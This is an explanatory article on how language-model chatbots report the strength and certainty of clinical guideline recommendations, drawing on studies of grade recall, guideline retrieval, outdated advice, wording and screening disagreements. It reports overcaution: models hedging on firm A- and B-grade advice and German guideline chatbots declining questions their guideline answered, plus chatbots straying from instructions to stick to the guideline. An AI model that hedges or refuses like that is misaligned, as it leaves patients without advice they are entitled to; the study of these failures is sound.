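The models' stated grades might have looked better with different claims. Of the 20,611 claims, 19,870 reported the finding of a single trial and were graded by the trial's rank on an automated score for risk of bias, with the top band graded moderate, the middle low and the bottom very low. Even an expert would struggle to tell from one sentence how well researchers had run a trial. The 25% benchmark makes the activation classifier look better than it otherwise would. The classifier named the right grade for a median of 47.0% of claims, but a model that answered "low" every time would have been right for 48.5% of the test claims.

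The study therefore gives good reason not to ask a model to grade a bare claim. It shows less about whether a model can reproduce a panel's published grade, since only 122 of the claims came from the USPSTF. It also didn't test closed models such as those behind ChatGPT, and other prompts might have improved the open models' results.

### Giving the model something to read

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, compared memory with several kinds of retrieval. It used articles from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians in which each article covers one condition.

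Google's Gemini 3 Flash broke the articles into possible diagnoses, tests, complications and branching treatment plans. It then wrote patient cases from them, each with marking criteria, and automated checks compared the results with the original article. The main test had 3,200 cases, split equally among diagnosis, investigations, treatment and complications. Seven Gemini models wrote a management plan for each case.

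An automated grader built on Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each plan on a four-point scale. A plan got the top rating if it matched the recommendation or offered an equally appropriate alternative. The bottom rating was for dangerous mistakes, such as an unsafe dose or a missed emergency. The study measured adherence to the recommendations as the share of plans that got the top rating.

The test provides little evidence of whether the grader can catch dangerous advice. The grader gave exactly the same rating as physicians for 178 of 200 plans, but the researchers had calibrated its instructions on those same plans, and physicians had rated only one of them a major deviation. The grader also gives higher scores to more thorough plans, although busy doctors have good reasons not to list every test in the textbook. Nine primary care physicians who wrote plans for 200 cases reached only 50.5% adherence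 on their own, mostly because they left things out, and 70.0% after seeing a model's suggestions.

These problems affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between sources, because the same grader marked every plan. The table gives adherence for the weakest and strongest of the seven models.

| What the model had to work from | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 71.6% | 83.1% |
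| Web search | 71.9% | 83.4% |
| Full articles that the model chose | 73.2% | 88.9% |
| Excerpts that the model chose | 78.5% | 91.3% |
| The right article, in full | 77.5% | 92.4% |
| The right excerpt | 86.1% | 96.2% |

Web search made almost no difference on these cases, which came from the American editions. The researchers suggest that the models had already learned American guidance fairly well. The right excerpt helped so much that the weakest model with it did better than the strongest model with web search.

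All seven models did better with excerpts than with full articles, because a full article also contains advice for other patients. In one case, a patient had a trapped nerve in the lower back and measurable weakness in the foot, which calls for an immediate MRI scan. Gemini 3.8 Flash ordered the scan in most runs when it had the excerpt, but usually delayed it when it had the full article, because it wrongly applied the rule for uncomplicated back pain that has lasted less than six weeks. A model could report the wrong grade in the same way if a guideline made a strong recommendation for one group and a conditional one for another.

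An excerpt can also be too short. In a case of Crohn's disease with a draining fistula, an abnormal channel near the anus, the model received only the section on investigations. It ordered every scan but left out the antibiotics, which were in the treatment section.

To find the right excerpt, Gemini 3.8 Flash could choose up to five of the 354 American articles by title. It included the right article in 97.3% of treatment cases but only 56.1% of diagnosis cases, where the symptoms could fit many conditions. Allowing more articles raised the chance of including the right one but also brought in more irrelevant text, and adherence hardly rose when more than three articles were allowed. A chatbot is therefore likely to find the grade more easily for a treatment question such as "Should I take this tablet?" than for a diagnosis question such as "Why does my side hurt?"

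Wang and Chen found that GPT-5 benefits only a little when a search finds related abstracts but not the right one. They took 500 questions that GPT-5 had answered wrongly and asked them again with abstracts to read. It answered 79% correctly with the correct abstract and 23% with the three most relevant other abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. With a random abstract, it answered 10% correctly, which is about what asking again might have achieved.

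Web search has a serious weakness as a source of grades. The results may include a news story or a clinic's advice page that repeats a recommendation without its strength, which the model can't then restore. The grader in the Google study checks what the model would do for the patient, so a plan could get full marks while presenting a conditional recommendation as a strong one.

### When the guidance has changed

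In the Google study, adherence from memory rose with each generation of the Flash models, from 74.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 83.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But a model can't recall a recommendation that a panel published after the model's training ended.

Bergamaschi and colleagues tested this by comparing BMJ Best Practice articles from December 2025 with those from September 2026. Editors had revised 283 of the American articles, 140 of them in ways that made a real clinical difference. The researchers turned those differences into 630 cases. Without outside sources, the seven models averaged 70.9% adherence to the new guidance and often gave the old recommendation. Web search raised adherence by 4.6 percentage points, and providing the updated article raised it by 15.0, although the models had to find the relevant part themselves.

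When the researchers gave the models the outdated article, every model did much worse than it had from memory alone. The same happened when they supplied an American article for a patient in another country, or the reverse. Models tend to follow the text they are given, which makes a store useful but also means that a neglected store can do more harm than having none.

A smaller study had already found a large benefit from supplying new guidance. In March 2024, the World Health Organization replaced its 2015 guideline on chronic hepatitis B. A few days later, Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues gave GPT-4 five invented cases in which the old and new guidelines differed (*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, 2025). One was a 36-year-old man with raised liver enzymes and 3,000 units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood. The new guideline recommends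 treating someone like him above 2,000 units, whereas the old threshold was 20,000.

Seven physicians rated the answers. Agreement with the new guideline averaged 51% when GPT-4 relied on its training and 91% when the researchers attached the guideline to the question. The physicians also scored how well the answers avoided errors, including mistakes about the type of recommendation or the level of evidence. That score rose from 2.60 to 2.91 out of 3, which suggests that attaching the guideline may help with grades as well as advice. The study covered only five cases and one old model, so it can't establish the size of the effect, but the direction matches Google's much larger study.

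A model's outdated memory can be hard to notice because most advice stays the same from one edition of a guideline to the next. When Tan and colleagues examined 20 cases in which GPT-4o had followed guidelines newer than the model, they found that some of the recommendations repeated older ones. American guidance recommends a yearly flu vaccine for almost everyone aged six months or over, and did so before GPT-4o existed. A developer who tests a model on a random sample of new guidelines may therefore wrongly conclude that its memory is current. Google's researchers avoided this by testing only what had changed.

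A guideline can also go out of date before anyone replaces it. Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, built ten chatbots for people in Germany with rheumatic diseases. Each used GPT-4o and the latest valid German guideline for one disease, and together they gave 6,291 answers between September 2025 and January 2026. One chatbot answered that no JAK inhibitors, a class of drugs that dampen the immune system, were specifically approved for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. This matched the guideline, but regulators had since approved such drugs, and a user named two of them in feedback.

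The chatbots sometimes answered from GPT-4o's general training, although their instructions told them to keep strictly to the guideline. Some of those answers were clinically appropriate, but a patient couldn't trace them to the guideline. In 263 cases a chatbot said it couldn't answer, but a rheumatologist judged that the guideline contained the answer in 45 of them. So giving a chatbot a store of guideline text doesn't guarantee that the search will find the relevant passage or that the model will use it.

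### What one stored record should hold

Building a searchable store of guidelines is now fairly easy, at least when they come from a single body. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, downloaded 300 guidelines from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and split them into 10,195 passages. Across 7,901 test queries, their search put the right passage first 81% of the time and in the top ten 99.1%. They then asked OpenAI's o4-mini 70 questions. The source text supported 99.5% of the content of its answers when it had the passages, and about 35% when it didn't. An unsupported answer is much harder to check, though it isn't necessarily wrong.

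However, a passage is a poor unit for storing a grade. Lewis and colleagues divided the guidelines at their headings, then split long sections and merged short ones. Dividing text this way can separate a recommendation from its strength or from the description of the people it applies to. It is safer to store one record per recommendation, with everything the model needs in it. Here is a record for the kidney stone tablet, with invented details.

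| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | "We suggest a daily tablet rather than no tablet." |
| Population | Adults who have had a kidney stone |
| Strength | Conditional, in favour (GRADE) |
| Certainty | Low for preventing stones, high for low potassium, low overall |
| Body | National Kidney Stone Panel |
| Country | Norway |
| Date | 12 March 2026 |
| Review date | 12 September 2026 |

The recommendation should be in the panel's own words, because a paraphrase can easily change its strength, for example from "we suggest" to "patients should take". The population field is there to stop the model from applying advice to the wrong person.

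Each entry should record strength and certainty in separate fields, using the terms of the original scheme. Where the panel gives certainty for each outcome, the entry should too. If this record said only "low", the model might tell the woman that the risk to her potassium was uncertain, when it is the best-established fact about the tablet. Where the certainty isn't available, as with a USPSTF grade B, the entry should say "not given separately" rather than offer a guess.

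The body and the country identify who issued the advice and where it applies. The kidney specialists' strong recommendation for the same tablet needs its own record, because merging the two recommendations would produce a grade that neither body gave.

A USPSTF I statement also needs a record, even though it recommends nothing. Without one, the model can't distinguish questions on which the panel found too little evidence from questions that nobody has entered in the store. Adding the absolute effects to each record would also be useful, so that the model doesn't have to find or calculate them.

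Software can do much of the data entry. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract most of these fields, including the issuing body, date, country, strength and evidence level. Human reviewers found no errors in the titles, dates and countries they checked. Accuracy was lowest for strength, at about 94%. At that rate, about 600 of every 10,000 recommendations would have a wrong or doubtful strength, and the model would present those errors as correct. A person who knows the grading scheme should check that field before a record goes live.

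### Keeping the store current

The list of extracted fields didn't include a review date, the day by which someone must confirm that the recommendation still stands. A working chatbot needs one, although a benchmark doesn't. In the Google study, 140 of the 354 American articles changed in clinically important ways in roughly nine months, so an annual check would leave many records out of date for months. A single guideline probably changes less often than a reference work that draws on many of them, but a store that covers all of medicine would need updates at a similar pace.

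The owner should update a record whenever the guideline body publishes a new edition or a regulator approves a drug or issues a safety warning, and use the review date to catch anything missed. The German chatbots would have passed a check limited to whether they had the latest guideline. The regulator's own list is a better source for questions about approval, because a guideline can only reflect approvals as of when it was written.

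When a new recommendation arrives, the owner has to remove the old record from the searchable store. If both remain, the search may return the old one, and the models in Google's study readily followed outdated text. The owner can archive the old version in case someone later needs to know why the chatbot gave a particular answer.

It is less obvious what to do with a record whose review date has passed without a check. The recommendation may still be good, and if the software withholds it, the model relies on its memory, which may contain the same recommendation without the grade. A reasonable compromise would be for the software to look for a newer version on the guideline body's website and, if there isn't one, pass on the record with a note that the check is overdue. None of these studies tested whether such a note makes a model more careful.

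All this takes staff time, and sometimes money for licences. A hospital could manage it for the conditions it treats most. The owner of a general assistant would find it much harder, because people in every country ask the assistant about every condition. The owner could start with common questions and those where a mistake would be dangerous. For everything else, the model could search the websites of guideline bodies directly, where the recommendation is most likely to appear with its grade.

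The model can still use its memory to interpret the question and decide what to look for. But if neither the store nor the search produces a grade, the model shouldn't supply one of its own. It can give the recommendation it found, name the source, and tell the person that it couldn't find out how strong the recommendation is.

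## Matching the wording of an answer to the grade

A model that has the right record must still express "conditional, low certainty" in sentences that a person without medical training will read correctly. It can err by presenting a tentative suggestion as an instruction or settled advice as one opinion among several.

A rule against one of these failures tends to cause the other. A model told never to sound surer than the evidence allows can most easily comply by hedging everything, so that even putting babies to sleep on their backs becomes something "many experts suggest". If it is told to be direct instead, it can most easily comply by writing "you should" everywhere, even about the kidney stone tablet. A model can follow either instruction without using the grade. A scoring rubric that penalises only one failure has the same weakness, because a model can get full marks by always committing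 the other.

### Advice that is too firm

Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, measured overselling separately from adherence, which is agreement between an answer's content and the guideline. They wrote a short clinical case for each of the 59 statements in four colorectal guidelines from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. In December 2025 they gave the cases to GPT-5.2 and asked for the most appropriate management under current guidelines.

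Three specialists marked each answer yes or no for adherence and for calibrated wording, and the majority decided each mark. Calibrated wording was as firm as the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence allowed, so an answer that used "should" or "must" for a weak recommendation failed.

GPT-5.2 followed the guideline in 91.5% of its answers, but only 74.6% had calibrated wording. Adherence was about the same for strong and weak recommendations. Calibration was 86.4% for the strong ones and 33.3% for the weak ones, so two out of three weak recommendations came out sounding wrong. Splitting the statements by evidence gave a similar gap: 90.2% for high or moderate quality and 44.4% for low. (The subgroup counts don't quite add up to the total, but they are out by only one answer.)

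The overall figure of 74.6% looks better than it is, because 44 of the 59 recommendations were strong, and a chatbot that wrote "should" every time would have matched the strength just as often. A developer who sees only the average could easily miss the problem.

The researchers then repeated the questions with an added instruction to match the wording to the strength of the recommendation and the evidence. Calibrated answers rose to 56 of 59 (94.9%), so the instruction can't have made GPT-5.2 noticeably timid about many of the strong recommendations. However, the raters may have let some timid answers through, because their definition of calibration focuses on wording that is too firm.

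One sentence in the prompt removed most of the overselling, which is encouraging for anyone writing a behavioral rule. But the prompt didn't include the grades, so GPT-5.2 had to recall or find them. It would probably do worse on less familiar guidelines, because models are bad at stating grades from memory.

The study covered one medical specialty and one model, GPT-5.2. The model answered each question only once per prompt, so another run might have given different wording. The raters, who were among the study's authors, knew the grade of each recommendation when they judged the answer. They needed it to make the comparison, but knowing that a recommendation is weak could make an ordinary "should" look worse. A stricter test would ask people who hadn't seen the grade to guess it from the answer.

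### Advice that is too vague

Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) found the opposite problem when the questions came from patients. In *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, they tested 35 models on all 142 recommendations listed on the USPSTF website in May 2025.

GPT-4o wrote a question for each recommendation as if from someone it applied to, such as a 70-year-old man who has smoked and wonders about screening for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. Each prompt also specified that the person wanted only non-binding, hypothetical advice. The researchers put the questions to 28 models in 2025 and ten in 2026, with three models tested in both years. GPT-4.1 mini judged twice whether each answer matched the recommendation, and the main results count only answers on which its two judgments agreed.

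Answers matched the recommendation 55.1% of the time in 2025 and 67.7% in 2026. Of the later models, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 87.8%, and Llama 4 Scout lowest, at 50.4%. Scores for the three models tested in both rounds hardly changed, so the improvement came from newer models. Agreement also varied widely by grade.

| USPSTF grade | Recommendations | Agreement, 2025 | Agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
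| A | 14 | 84.8% | 93.3% |
| B | 40 | 72.9% | 83.9% |
| C | 8 | 91.8% | 94.9% |
| D | 22 | 61.7% | 82.7% |
| I | 58 | 28.3% | 40.7% |

Agreement was highest for grade C, even though advice to offer a service selectively seems like it should be harder to reproduce than a plain yes or no. Johnson and Gaissmaier explain that the models gave grade C advice about nearly everything. An answer that lists some benefits, says the decision is personal and recommends talking with the doctor agrees with a C whether or not the model has any information about the service.

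As a check, GPT-4.1 mini sorted the answers into four groups: for the service, against it, equivocating or sending the person elsewhere, and reporting a lack of evidence. It put 98% of the 2025 answers and 84.7% of the 2026 answers in the equivocating group. In one of these, a pregnant woman had asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet about counseling to support breastfeeding, a grade B service. The model described the benefits, then said that the decision was personal and might depend on her goals and the time she had. GPT-4.1 mini had counted this answer as a match when its only options were match and no match.

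These rates overstate how often models hedge. The equivocating group includes answers that gave a view but also advised the person to consult someone, which is sometimes good advice. The prompt's mention of hypothetical advice also encouraged caution. When the researchers sent the question alone, the 2026 rate fell to 50.8%, while overall agreement with the USPSTF hardly changed. Few people would describe their question as hypothetical, so the lower figure is probably closer to ordinary use.

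Other changes to the prompt had mixed effects. Asking the model to reason step by step raised GPT-5.5's agreement to 96.0%, the highest in the study. Adding worked examples pushed equivocation back up to 98.1% across the ten models. Other chatbots had written those prompts, and their examples may also have been hedged. Developers who plan to teach tone by example should first check the examples for hedging.

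The models did better when they had to give a letter grade instead of advice. Across all models, 62.9% of the letters were right in 2025 and 79.7% in 2026, and the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, got 94.4%. Models can probably recall USPSTF letters more easily than most grades because so many medical websites repeat them. Most of the mistakes involved I statements. The higher scores suggest that some models have more information about a recommendation than their advice conveys, and that a chatbot might give better advice if it had to establish the grade first.

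No clinician checked GPT-4.1 mini's judgments, and the questions were simulated, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The pattern across grades is better supported because it appeared in both rounds.

The two studies are compatible. Maida and colleagues asked, as a clinician would, for the most appropriate management, which calls for a single answer. Johnson and Gaissmaier's simulated patients asked whether they should do something and said they would decide for themselves. A model may well overstate the strength of a recommendation to a doctor and hedge too much about the same recommendation to a patient, so a rule has to cover both failures.

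### Separate words for strength and certainty

GRADE has standard phrases for reporting an effect at each level of certainty. Applied to a tablet that prevents kidney stones, they run as follows:

- High: "The tablet prevents stones."
- Moderate: "The tablet probably prevents stones." ("Likely" also works.)
- Low: "The tablet may prevent stones." ("The evidence suggests" is an alternative.)
- Very low: "The evidence is very uncertain about whether the tablet prevents stones."

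These phrases describe only what a treatment does. To advise on whether to take it, panels that use GRADE usually write "we recommend" for a strong recommendation and "we suggest" for a conditional one.

A model needs separate wording for the strength of advice and the certainty of evidence, because strong advice sometimes rests on low-certainty evidence, as with the advice against testosterone for men with prostate cancer. If the model used one scale for both, its answer might be, "Men with prostate cancer may want to avoid testosterone." That wording lets doubt about the evidence weaken the advice, so the warning sounds optional. A better answer would be, "Don't take testosterone if you have prostate cancer. It may help the cancer spread, and although the evidence for that is weak, the risk isn't worth taking."

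The opposite mistake is possible with chemotherapy for inoperable lung cancer, where the evidence is good but the recommendation is weak. Because the evidence justifies confidence in the benefit, a model could overstate the recommendation as "you should have chemotherapy."

In English, "may" can mean that something is possible or that someone has permission, and "should" can introduce advice or a prediction. So "You may take the tablet, which should help" could be a fair summary of several different grades.

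Maida and colleagues' scoring has a related problem, because it gave a single calibration mark for both the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. Readers can't tell which of the two GPT-5.2 got wrong. The scoring could also have penalised a firm "should" for a strong recommendation based on low-quality evidence, even though the panel sometimes intended that.

The table below gives one way to keep the two judgments apart.

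| Strength and certainty | Verb for the advice | Verb for the effect | Place of the person's values | Name the grade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, high or moderate | "Do" or "don't" | "Prevents" or "probably prevents" | Only if the person raises them | Only if asked |
| Strong, low or very low | "Do" or "don't", with the panel's reason | "May prevent" or "very uncertain" | Brief | Yes, both parts in words |
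| Conditional, high or moderate | "Consider" or "the panel suggests" | "Prevents" or "probably prevents" | Central: say what would tip the choice | Yes, the strength in words |
| Conditional, low or very low | "Consider" or "the panel suggests" | "May prevent" or "very uncertain" | Central, along with how much doubt the person can accept | Yes, both parts in words |

If different outcomes have different ratings, each effect needs its own verb. The kidney stone tablet "may" prevent stones, but it does lower potassium.

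The last column includes the phrase "in words" because a letter means little on its own. *Can you trust clinical practice guidelines for laparoscopic surgery?* reviewed 63 guidelines and found eleven recognised grading systems in them, as well as others the guideline writers had devised themselves. A reader who sees "grade B" can't tell whether it describes the advice or the evidence. A sentence such as "The panel advises this firmly, although the studies behind it are weak" describes both, and the reader doesn't need a key to understand it.

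Some guidelines have no grade for the model to translate. *An interpretive review of consensus statements on clinical guideline development* notes that the UK's NICE guides its writers on how to convey a recommendation's strength through wording instead of explicit categories. A chatbot that loosely paraphrases a NICE recommendation can therefore remove the only sign of its strength.

A missing grade doesn't always mean weak advice. Panels using GRADE can issue good practice statements, which carry no evidence rating because the benefit is obvious enough that a formal review would waste time. But Norris (2024) points out in *GRADE Good Practice Statements* that some panels use the label where they shouldn't. A chatbot can pass on such a statement plainly, but it shouldn't describe the evidence as strong or weak when nobody has rated it.

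### A man of 60 asks about prostate screening

Suppose a 60-year-old man in the United States has no symptoms and asks a chatbot whether he should have a PSA test. The test measures the blood level of a protein called prostate-specific antigen, which can be high because of prostate cancer or for harmless reasons.

USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2018) gives screening a C for men aged 55 to 69. The task force concluded with moderate certainty that the net benefit is small for some men. It says each man should decide after discussing the benefits and harms, and tells clinicians not to screen men who don't express a preference for it. An update is in progress. In November 2026 the task force took up recommendations for the first time since March 2025, but AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) lists the three drafts on the agenda as cervical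 cancer, alcohol and perinatal depression.

An oversold answer might read:

> "Yes, at 60 you should have a PSA test. It's a simple blood test, and finding prostate cancer early saves lives. In a large European trial, screening cut the risk of the cancer spreading by 30%."

The 30% is accurate. It represents a fall from about 10 cases in 1,000 men to about 7, and the answer doesn't mention any harms. An equivocal answer would leave out even more:

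> "PSA screening has potential benefits and risks, and guidelines vary. The right choice depends on personal factors, so it's best to talk to your doctor."

The task force wants men to weigh particular benefits against particular harms, but this answer supplies neither, and its wording could apply to almost any test. A rater comparing it with the recommendation would probably still count it as a match, because it sounds a lot like a grade C.

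The figures he needs are in a one-page summary, USPSTF's *Is Prostate Cancer Screening Right for You?* A calibrated answer could use them like this:

> "If you have no symptoms, you need the test only if you want it. The US Preventive Services Task Force says men aged 55 to 69 should weigh the benefits and harms for themselves, because the overall benefit is probably small. For every 1,000 men offered screening, about 1 avoids dying of prostate cancer over 10 to 15 years and 3 avoid having it spread, while another 5 die of it despite treatment. About 240 get a positive result, and 100 of them have cancer, but for 20 to 50 of those 100 it would never have caused any harm. About 80 have surgery or radiation, which leaves 50 with erection problems and 15 leaking urine, although age and the cancer itself account for some of that. This advice dates from 2018, and the task force is updating it.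 In November 2026, the American Cancer Society went further and recommended a test every two years at your age, once you understand the harms. You might have the test if you'd accept a fair chance of side effects for a small chance of avoiding death from this cancer, but not if you'd hate to go through treatment for a cancer that was harmless. Are you Black, or has your father or a brother had prostate cancer? If so, your risk is higher."

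Here "your decision" conveys the C and "probably" conveys the moderate certainty. The opening also includes what happens if he does nothing, which the equivocal answer leaves out. The remark about age and the cancer comes from a footnote to the summary. The figures for side effects are totals among treated men, so a chatbot that attributed all 50 cases of erection problems to treatment would overstate the harm.

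Until recently, the American Cancer Society advised most men to discuss the test with a clinician. On 12 November 2026, it replaced that advice with a direct recommendation for men of average risk aged 50 to 69, and asked clinicians to make sure that men understand the benefits, limitations and harms before starting (American Cancer Society, 2026). The next day, *ACS strengthens recommendation for prostate cancer screening* (2026), a commentary in The Cancer Letter, warned in its subtitle that "many will hear the endorsement and ignore the limitations." A chatbot that shortened the new guideline to "men over 50 should have a PSA test" would make that more likely. The oversold answer above does much the same, so it misrepresents the society's position as well as the task force's.

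Panels can word their advice differently even when their figures are similar. The Canadian Task Force's *Prostate Cancer*, an infographic, reports almost the same results for 1,000 screened men: 102 cancers found, 5 deaths despite screening and 1 death avoided. Its heading says that the harms "greatly outweigh the benefits." The American task force looked at similar numbers and left the choice to each man. Since the numbers could support either position, a model should take its verb from the panel rather than work it out from the numbers, and tell the person which panel that is.

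### How people read hedges, numbers and long answers

Careful wording helps only if people notice it and understand it as intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested this with sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Readers typically took the phrase to mean a considerably lower probability, even when they could consult the definitions. Their estimates were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the number next to the words. "May" and "probably" are even less precise, and GRADE doesn't assign them a probability, so a chatbot should put the size of the effect beside them whenever it has the figure.

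Whether a hedge is in the first person can also matter. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

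That is awkward here, because impersonal wording is accurate when the doubt lies in the research. A plain sentence such as "The studies are weak, and better ones could change this advice" may be harder to overlook than a "may" in the middle of a paragraph, but the experiment didn't test sentences like that.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people had more confidence in a language model's answer when its explanation was longer, even when the extra length didn't make the answer more accurate. A long list of caveats could therefore make an answer seem more authoritative, the opposite of what its writer intended. The calibrated answer about the PSA test is long, so a chatbot could reasonably give the opening, the one death avoided and the 80 men treated, and then offer the rest.

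Medical training doesn't guarantee a correct reading either. *How can we improve the interpretation of systematic reviews?* describes a study by Lai and colleagues in which medical students, who had taken a fuller course in evidence-based medicine, matched the abstract of a review to the right conclusion better than hospital practitioners did. Most people who ask a chatbot about a screening test have taken no such course, so they depend on the wording alone.

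How equivocation affects people is less clear. Johnson and Gaissmaier note that "talk to your doctor" might prompt someone to find out more, or might only make the chatbot seem unreliable, and they call for research on which happens. They also grant that cautious answers can encourage people to take part in decisions about their care. That is a good argument for caution where the panel left room for choice, but a much weaker one for syphilis screening in pregnancy, which has an A grade. Claude Opus 4.8 handled that question well in their study. It began with a yes, gave and explained the grade, and mentioned the woman's obstetric provider only at the end, as someone who could consider her circumstances and explain the tests.

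### A draft rule

This rule is an illustration. It assumes that the model has the grade.

> Match the firmness of your advice to the strength of the recommendation, and the wording of each effect to the certainty of the evidence for it. If the recommendation is strong, give it in the first sentence and add no doubts beyond those the panel raised or the person's circumstances create. If it is conditional, say in the first sentence that the choice depends on the person. Then give the main benefit and harm, using numbers if you have them, and say why someone might choose either way. When you suggest seeing a clinician, say what the clinician can add.

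Overselling would show up as "you should" in answers about conditional recommendations, or as a benefit mentioned without any harms. Equivocation would show up as "it depends" at the start of answers to A and D questions. If the model words a strong recommendation based on weak evidence as "you may want to", it is still using one scale for both the strength of the recommendation and the certainty of the evidence. Testers should count errors separately for strong and conditional recommendations, because a change to the rule may reduce overselling only by increasing equivocation, or the reverse.

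## When guideline bodies disagree

A chatbot can match its wording to a panel's grade only if it can identify which panel to follow. On many questions, several competent bodies have given different advice.

Suppose a 42-year-old woman asks a chatbot whether she should have a mammogram, an X-ray that can show breast cancer before anyone can feel a lump. She has no symptoms and is at average risk. The American College of Physicians, or ACP (2026), defines average risk as no history of breast cancer or of a high-risk lesion, no inherited mutation or syndrome that raises the risk, and no high-dose radiation to the chest at a young age. Neergaard (2026) reported in *When should you get a mammogram?* that American health groups disagree on whether women should start at 40, 45 or 50, and on how often they should go.

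### Advice for a woman of 42 in three countries

In 2024, USPSTF gave a B grade to mammograms every two years for women aged 40 to 74, concluding with moderate certainty that the net benefit is moderate. The American Cancer Society's 2015 guideline recommends that women start routine screening at 45, with a mammogram every year until 54 and preferably every two years after that, according to AAFP's summary for family doctors, *ACS Releases Guideline on Breast Cancer Screening*. Women aged 40 to 44 may start early if they wish.

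Canada's position is harder to state. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Breast Cancer Update Draft Recommendations* (2024) advised against systematic screening for women in their forties, but would offer a mammogram every two to three years to those who still want one after learning the benefits and harms. The government suspended the task force in March 2025, while the guideline was still a draft, and launched a replacement committee in June 2026 (Ritchie, 2026, *Canada launches new preventive health advisory committee after disbanding task force*). The old task force's *Full Guidelines* web page describes its 2011 and 2018 guidelines as no longer current and refers readers to the draft.

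The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71.

| Body | Date | Advice at 42 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPSTF | 2024 | Have a mammogram every two years | B |
| American Cancer Society | 2015 | May start yearly mammograms now; should start at 45 | Conditional now ("qualified" in the society's terms), strong at 45 |
| Canadian task force | 2024 (draft) | No systematic screening; every two to three years if she wants it | Conditional, very low certainty |
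| UK programme | Current practice | No invitation until 50 | None |

The figures behind this advice are difficult to compare. USPSTF used computer models to estimate that starting at 40 instead of 50 prevents about 1.3 more breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening. The Canadian task force estimated that, over ten years, screening 1,000 women in their forties prevents about 0.3 deaths and causes roughly 370 false alarms, about 55 of them leading to a biopsy, and 2 cases of overdiagnosis (finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble). Some of the deaths that screening at 45 prevents would have happened after 55, so a ten-year count can miss part of the benefit.

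The American models also estimate 1,376 false alarms and 14 overdiagnosed cancers per 1,000 women, but those totals cover all screening from age 40 to 74. A chatbot that put 1.3 deaths prevented beside 1,376 false alarms would be comparing the benefit of one extra decade of screening with the harms of more than three decades.

The figures usually cited in the UK, about 5 deaths prevented and 15 women overdiagnosed per 1,000, are for women screened from 50 to 70. The American Cancer Society based its starting age for screening partly on how common breast cancer is. About 6 in 1,000 women develop it between 40 and 44, 9 between 45 and 49, and 11 between 50 and 54. The risk for women in their late forties is therefore closer to the risk for women in their early fifties than for women in their early forties.

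### Where the disagreement comes from

Guideline bodies disagree partly because they wrote their guidelines at different times. USPSTF gave breast cancer screening for women in their forties a C grade in 2016. It later raised the grade to a B because breast cancer had become more common in women under 50 and because it had new modelling, according to NEJM Clinician's *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations*. The American Cancer Society wrote its guideline before either development.

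The case for screening can also weaken as treatment improves. In Canada, deaths from breast cancer fell from 41.7 per 100,000 women in 1989 to an estimated 21.8 in 2024, and the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care cites improving treatment as a reason. When treatment saves more women whose cancers are found late, early detection prevents fewer deaths. Most of the large mammography trials recruited women before the newer treatments existed, so a panel has to decide how much to rely on the trials' results.

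Panels also differ in what they accept as evidence. The Canadian draft drew on more than 165 trials, observational studies, models and other sources, as MDedge reported in *New Canadian BC Guidelines Emphasize Personal Choice*. ACP started from other bodies' guidelines and left out the American Cancer Society's. Crandall, speaking for ACP, explained in Healio's *ACP issues new guidance on breast cancer screening in women* that ACP considers guidelines expired after five years.

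Guidelines can also differ because the populations they cover differ. USPSTF notes that Black women are about 40% more likely than White women to die of breast cancer. MDedge's *ACOG Updates Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines* reports that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists has also moved its starting age to 40, partly because earlier screening benefits racial groups at higher risk more. A panel that must set one starting age for a population with these differences in risk has a reason to set an early one.

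Health systems pay for screening in different ways. The UK programme has to fund every mammogram it offers, so its starting age is partly a budget decision. In the United States, an A or B grade from the USPSTF requires most insurers to cover a service without a copay. AcademyHealth explains that the USPSTF has long kept cost out of its grades for this reason, although the law that set up the task force mentions cost. Capacity can also limit screening. *Breast cancer screening age drops to 40* (Gerrard, 2026) reports that Manitoba is lowering its eligible age to 40. Elizabeth Glaseman, who had breast cancer at 37, welcomed the change but asked whether the province has the machines, staff and space for it.

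Professional and financial interests are the hardest cause of disagreement to weigh. HealthDay's *ACP Updates Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations* (2026) reports that the American College of Radiology and the Society of Breast Imaging responded to ACP's advice by saying that women should have yearly mammograms from 40 and that ACP's approach might contribute to thousands of additional deaths. Radiologists earn money from mammograms, but they also see the cancers that mammograms find, so income may not be the main reason for their view.

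Canada tried to limit such conflicts by letting oncologists advise its panel but not vote. The Conversation's *Ignoring reason and evidence* still called the decision on women in their forties "perplexing and dangerous" and suggested that the task force had made up its mind in advance.

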